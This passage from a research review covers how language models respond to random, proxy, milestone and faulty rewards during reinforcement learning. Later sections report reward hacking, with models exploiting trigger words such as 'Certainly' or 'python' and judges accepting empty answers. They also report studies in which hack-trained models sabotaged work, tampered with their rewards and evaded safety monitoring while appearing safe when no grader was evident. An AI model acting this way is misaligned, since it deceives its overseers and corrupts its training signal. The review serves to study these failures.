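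Memorisation and clipping can also act together, because a memorised answer consists of tokens to which the model already assigns a very high probability, and clipping would favour those tokens.

### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the network that retrieves these answers. They took a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on uninformative or wrong rewards and restored part of the original weights in layers 18 to 20. Its accuracy on MATH-500 problems they considered memorised fell from 98% to 86%. The change had no effect on LiveMathBench.

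They also changed the strength of selected neurons while the model was answering. In layer 18, strengthening them raised accuracy on contaminated tests by 4.4 points, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8 points. The changes had no consistent effect on the clean test. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they show that the layers influence the answers.

Yan and colleagues do not show that memory explains the whole gain. They treated problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised, but it may have solved some of them by using a better method or format. In a further test, they weakened the neurons only when a detector found signs of memory. The detector flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems, but weakening the neurons made the model fail only 19 of them. The other answers may not have depended on memory, or weakening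 the neurons may not have been enough to block it.

Yan and colleagues limit their claim to the Qwen2.5 family. Even within that family, the model improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that this smaller gain came from better formatting and abilities the model already had.

### Does a stronger model benefit more?

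Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards outside the Qwen-Math family. They trained a Llama model that had already learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training broke down around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. When trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions, this model and the larger QwQ-32B improved early on, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated with little overall gain.

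They explain this by how many of a model's answers are already correct. If n of 16 answers are correct, the signal in favour of correct answers under a correct reward is

n(16 − n)/16

Chen and colleagues show that this is the average loss under random rewards. It is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less. They also show that a smaller share of a strong model's loss comes from rewarding wrong answers.

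The average loss equals the whole signal, so none of it is left to favour correct answers. This loss is also as small with 2 correct answers as with 14. The formula helps explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less during training, but not why the score rises.

Mao and colleagues tested the role of the starting model more directly, using versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. The test problems were newly generated school arithmetic, so the model could not have memorised them.

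Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards then raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. Shortly after the developers then began training the model on selected high-quality text, it solved 13.5% of the problems, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

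Most of that average gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended with scores between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the 12 versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. The large gains show that random rewards can work without memorised test questions, but their effect is unreliable.

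The researchers also trained the version from the end of pretraining and the slightly later one on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. The number of correct answers that happened to be rewarded was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. The later version responded more strongly because of something it had already learned.

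In another test, the training prompts contained random tokens instead of maths problems. When an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning came before the tokens, the score rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned any solutions from these prompts, but the instruction may have led it to practise a useful way of answering.

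Mao and colleagues therefore propose random rewards as a test of what a model can almost do already. They acknowledge that the improvement may be shallow. For example, the model may more reliably give answers that it could sometimes give before. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) suggests that random rewards are most likely to help when training uses a narrow set of questions that the model can often answer.

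The studies agree that random rewards can raise scores and that the effect depends on the model. Memorization probably explains part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it can't explain OLMo-2's gains on new problems. Researchers still dispute whether clipping causes any of the gains and how much of the gains would remain with a better prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves warn in the 2026 version of their paper that large gains in Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in ability.

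### How similar is this to a random planner?

Random rewards and random targets can both improve results without any information about the right solution. Random targets could teach the Sokoban agents a new skill, steering the ball, whereas random rewards seem to have made some language models rely more on what they had learned in pretraining.

The format reward is a closer match to a random target. It depends on whether the model puts a box around its answer, which has little to do with solving the problem, and the model can learn to earn it every time. An even closer match would be to ask for a randomly chosen feature, such as a certain number of steps, and reward only the answers that have it.

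The two kinds of reward also do harm differently. A planner's reward can steer an agent toward a target that leaves it in a bad position, but a random reward gives a language model no target, so the harm comes from drift or from strengthening a bad habit.

A coin-toss reward could help separate the possible causes of the gains in Sokoban. Experimenters could train a second agent that sees the grid and the random targets but gets its bonus at random times, as often as the original agent did. If the original agent still did better, the advantage would have to come from the reward for reaching targets, since both agents would see the same grid.

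## What does this imply for proxy rewards in training AI agents?

Random targets often conflicted with the aims of Sokoban, yet agents rewarded for reaching them solved about three times as many of the hardest puzzles with pegs. This tolerance of imperfect proxies may not extend to AI agents generally, such as language models that write software or use websites, because the planner experiment had three favourable conditions. Agents still received the game's own reward during training, a program could tell exactly whether they had solved a puzzle, and the researchers judged them only on their success in the game.

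Agents in practical use often lack these conditions. A coding agent may earn its reward when its code passes a set of tests. Tests can miss errors, so in that case even the task's own reward is a proxy. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. For 28.5% of the sampled problems, an automated attacker found a solution that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

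### Milestones alongside the task's reward

Language-model agents have the same trouble with sparse rewards as the Sokoban agents. GRPO gives every action in a run the same credit, based on the final result. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured how often partial progress goes unrewarded in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. Late in training, 39% of the agent's runs completed a useful part of the task but received no reward because they failed in the end.

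Their method, BEACON, adds a reward for milestones, which are changes that a program can check, such as picking up an object. If the agent reaches a milestone at step m, an earlier action at step t earns

r = R × 0.95^(m − t)

where R is the full milestone reward. An action ten steps before the milestone therefore earns about 0.6R. BEACON compares these rewards only among runs that reached the same milestone, then adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage. A good early action can thus get credit even if the agent fails later.

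The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld and on WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a product in a simulated online shop. These are the success rates:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Task's reward only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Task's reward and milestones | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Same, with half the milestones missing | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Same, with random milestones | 74.2% | 57.6% |
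| Milestones only | 23.4% | 67.9% |

The gain was largest in long tasks. In ALFWorld tasks that need more than seven steps, milestones raised success from 53.5% to 92.9%.

Random milestones hardly helped. They were five arbitrary positions in each run, so the agent, unlike the Sokoban agents with random targets, could not see them or aim for them and got no practice in reaching anything.

The last row shows what can happen when agents train without the true reward. In ALFWorld, the agent did far worse with milestones alone than with no milestones. Wang and colleagues explain that it can learn actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. In WebShop, where the milestones are pages on the way to the right product and so are close to the task itself, the agent did better with milestones alone than with the task's reward alone. Whether a proxy can replace the true reward therefore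 depends on how closely the two match in that task.

BEACON needs a program that recognises milestones. *MileGPO* (2026) instead infers them from the agent's own runs, by looking for states that recur in successes and traps that recur in failures. It attributes its gains to careful weighting of the credit these states receive, since not every state on a successful route marks progress.

### Progress as judged by another model

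In a mathematical argument, there may be no milestone that a program can check. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, used a second language model, the prover, to judge each step. The reward for a step is the change it makes to the prover's chance of reaching the right answer:

A_μ(s, a) = Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s)

Here s is the solution so far and a is the next step. V_μ is the prover's chance of success before the step, and Q_μ is its chance afterwards. Training then credits the step with

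Q_π(s, a) + αA_μ(s, a)

where Q_π is the chance that the model in training will itself succeed after the step, and α sets the weight of the prover's judgement.

Rewarding the change in the prover's chance of success matters, because a strong prover can succeed from almost any starting point. When the researchers rewarded a strong prover's chance of success itself, the model learned only to rephrase the question. Similarly, the agent in the corridor could collect the bonus for entering a cell without getting closer to the goal.

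A prover can also be too strong to measure progress. Suppose a step raises a model's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2. A stronger prover can be the same model with K attempts, which succeeds if any attempt does. If its chance on one attempt is q, its chance on K attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^K:

| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
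| Four attempts | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 attempts | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

With four attempts, the prover separates good steps from useless ones more clearly than the model itself does. With 32, it separates them poorly because it nearly always succeeds after either kind of step. A very weak prover also separates them poorly, because it fails after both.

Setlur and colleagues trained versions of Google's Gemma with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Adding the progress reward made both models more than 7% more accurate than rewarding only the final answer, and they learned about six times as fast. The smaller model was the better prover, even for training the larger one. The models in training soon outperformed both provers, but rewards based on the provers still helped.

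A weak prover can therefore improve a stronger agent, but this does not justify random advice. The researchers' theory requires the prover to distinguish between the agent's steps, and to rank them in a way that doesn't conflict too much with a ranking based on the agent's own chances of success.

Policy invariance also doesn't protect this method, although its reward looks like a potential-based one. Over a whole solution, the progress scores add up to the final result minus the prover's initial chance of success, so the total would favour the same policy as the task's reward. But the update credits each step only with its own progress, so a promising step gets credit even when the rest of the solution fails. This helps the model explore but removes the cancellation that the proof relies on. The reward for the final answer still has to correct any misleading progress scores.

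Judging progress this way requires many attempts to finish the task from each step. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a robot can't do this, because nobody can return it to the same state at will. *AgentPRM* (2025) extends progress scores from reasoning to agents, and estimates them with temporal-difference learning instead of repeated attempts. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives a score from an agent already trained by reinforcement learning and the reference model used in that training. It uses the score to choose between runs and locate failures. These uses require less of the score than a reward would, because the agent can't learn to inflate it.

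Another study that Gupta and Joshi review shows the danger of relying on a judge alone. It used a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, as the only reward for training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The trained model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 71% to 31%. Consulting the judge only when every answer in a group had failed avoided this kind of reward hacking.

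### Random errors mostly slow learning

All the successful methods above still needed a reliable check of the final result. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the check makes random errors. Let TPR be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The difference between them is

J = TPR − FPR

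A perfect checker has J = 1, and a checker no better than chance has J = 0. In a simplified model of GRPO, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is negative, they become more common.

For example, suppose half the model's answers are wrong. With a perfect checker, J/σ is 2. With a checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, J/σ is about 1, so the model improves about half as fast. With a checker that accepts 40% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, the model gets worse.

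According to this theory, any positive J eventually leads to the same result, but training stops long before then. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, models trained at J = 0.3 scored 14.6 when the reward errors were mainly acceptances of wrong code and 16.0 when they were mainly rejections of correct code. Models trained with accurate rewards scored 20.8.

Some models also tolerate reward errors much better than others. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%, while a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence of tolerance may not apply as well to other model families.

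### Errors that the agent can learn to trigger

The theory assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. This fails if the checker makes a mistake whenever an answer has some other recognisable feature, because the model can learn to produce that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such mistakes into a checker for sums of decimal numbers and trained two models with it. They then measured the share of answers that were really correct:

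| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

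Rejecting a common format did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid that format. Even when the checker rejected everything in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. Once a model put "Certainly" in every answer, it always got the reward, so the reward no longer trained it to improve its arithmetic.

Even so, the Qwen model with the "Certainly" reward did much better than before training, when it solved 20.6%. Part of that gain may only reflect less random word choice, since the untrained model solved 53.3% when the researchers made it favour its most probable words more strongly.

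The two trigger words had different effects because the models associated them with different habits. The models usually wrote "Certainly" and then solved the problem normally. With "python", they wrote code they could not run and made up its output. Writing code had correlated with correct answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but here it led the models to stop calculating.

Egashira and colleagues measured this relationship by averaging the true advantage of the answers that contained a given phrase. A positive average means that these answers were better than the others. They then trained OLMo with a checker that accepted every answer containing the phrase:

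| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Average true advantage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The number of errors at the start was a poor guide to how much harm they did. A common phrase linked to wrong answers was disastrous, while a rarer one did almost no harm because the model stopped using it before learning to exploit it. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, the models reached a plateau. When it accepted only those on one side, it made fewer errors but the results were worse, probably because all the errors pushed the model in the same direction.

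A random planner chooses its targets by chance, but the reward for reaching them is not a random error, because the agent can learn to earn it. Whether this reward helps depends on whether the behaviour that earns it is also useful in the game. Steering accurately from cell to cell is useful in hard Sokoban puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, obeying a random target often wastes a move, and the agent stopped improving early, much like the models that learned to write "Certainly". The fact that random targets helped in Sokoban therefore does not imply that an exploitable error in a reward is harmless.

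Real checkers have such errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with a judge that was easily swayed by phrases that sound like the start of an argument. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the models learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. Models that can tamper with the checker are most likely to do so when honest rewards are scarce, and this scarcity is also the usual reason for adding a proxy.

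Gupta and Joshi found no studies of training agents on long tasks with faulty checkers, only audits of the checkers. Evidence from arithmetic and short reasoning problems shows that exploitable errors can ruin training, but we can't tell from it how often this will happen with agents.

### What a task score can miss

A checker can grade every answer correctly without evaluating how the model reached it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks, rewarding only the final answer. They then tested whether cutting its written reasoning short changed the answer, and whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

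Training generally improved accuracy, but the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 tasks and became less sufficient for working out the answer in 17. In many of these tasks, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the training gave little incentive to rely on the written reasoning. Extra rewards for influential and sufficient reasoning fixed both problems without lowering accuracy, so these auxiliary rewards improved qualities that the task's reward did not measure.

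An agent's goal can also differ from the intended one without lowering its score in training. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the true objective only during training. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game where the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. The task's reward was correct throughout, but during training the agent could earn it by pursuing either the coin or the end of the level.

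Learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model trained first on synthetic documents about ways to cheat and then on the company's real coding environments. It learned reward hacking, and in tests it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, so a developer who checked only the chats would have missed it.

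Later experiments found narrower effects. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments but did not become broadly misaligned. The synthetic documents in the Anthropic study may partly explain the difference.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports a result between these two. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring, but it behaved well in tests without an obvious grader. Its misbehaviour seems to depend on whether there is a reward to pursue, so those tests would make it look safe.

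In these experiments, developers deliberately allowed or encouraged reward hacking. The results show that training on a flawed reward can leave tendencies that appear only in particular situations, but they don't show that milestone rewards or a planner's targets have this effect.

### Does the true reward undo what a proxy taught?

One view is that an auxiliary reward works like scaffolding. It helps the agent to its first successes, and the true reward then corrects any bad habits. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was designed with this in mind. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward for the part of the system that divides work among several agents:

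r = r_perf + λ₁r_parallel + λ₂r_finish

The first term rewards performance on the task, and the other two encourage parallel work. The weights on those two terms fall to zero during training so that the system can't keep getting reward for starting unnecessary agents. The company has not published tests that isolate the effect of removing these rewards.

BEACON offers firmer evidence for this view, since restoring the task's reward raised success in ALFWorld from 23.4% to 91.4%. Egashira and colleagues also found that a little accurate feedback can help a lot. When they used a perfect checker in one of every ten training steps, errors that would otherwise have caused a plateau mostly just slowed learning. They needed it in every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python".

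But in most cases, the models kept using the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, because the perfect checker didn't penalize the word. Once every answer contained it, the faulty checker rewarded all answers equally, so only the perfect checker still affected training, and the arithmetic improved.

This supports the opposing view, that auxiliary rewards can leave agents with lasting habits that don't show up in task scores. Training on the true reward removes a habit only to the extent that the habit lowers that reward. With enough training, a detour that makes the agent fail will tend to disappear, but a harmless one can survive and cause problems when the situation changes. Fading out the proxy stops it from strengthening the habit, but doesn't by itself train the agent to drop the habit.

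Training examples can teach a model to cheat even when few of them involve cheating. Gupta and Joshi describe six models first trained on worked solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true scores collapsed. Removing the examples that failed on the true reward prevented this. The other four models cheated little or not at all.

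The planner experiment can't show which view fits its agents, because they were still earning rewards for reaching targets when the researchers measured success. To find out, experimenters could remove the reward for reaching targets, continue training on the game's reward, and then show the agent targets that lead away from the solution. If the agent still followed them, its habit of following targets would have persisted without the reward that created it.
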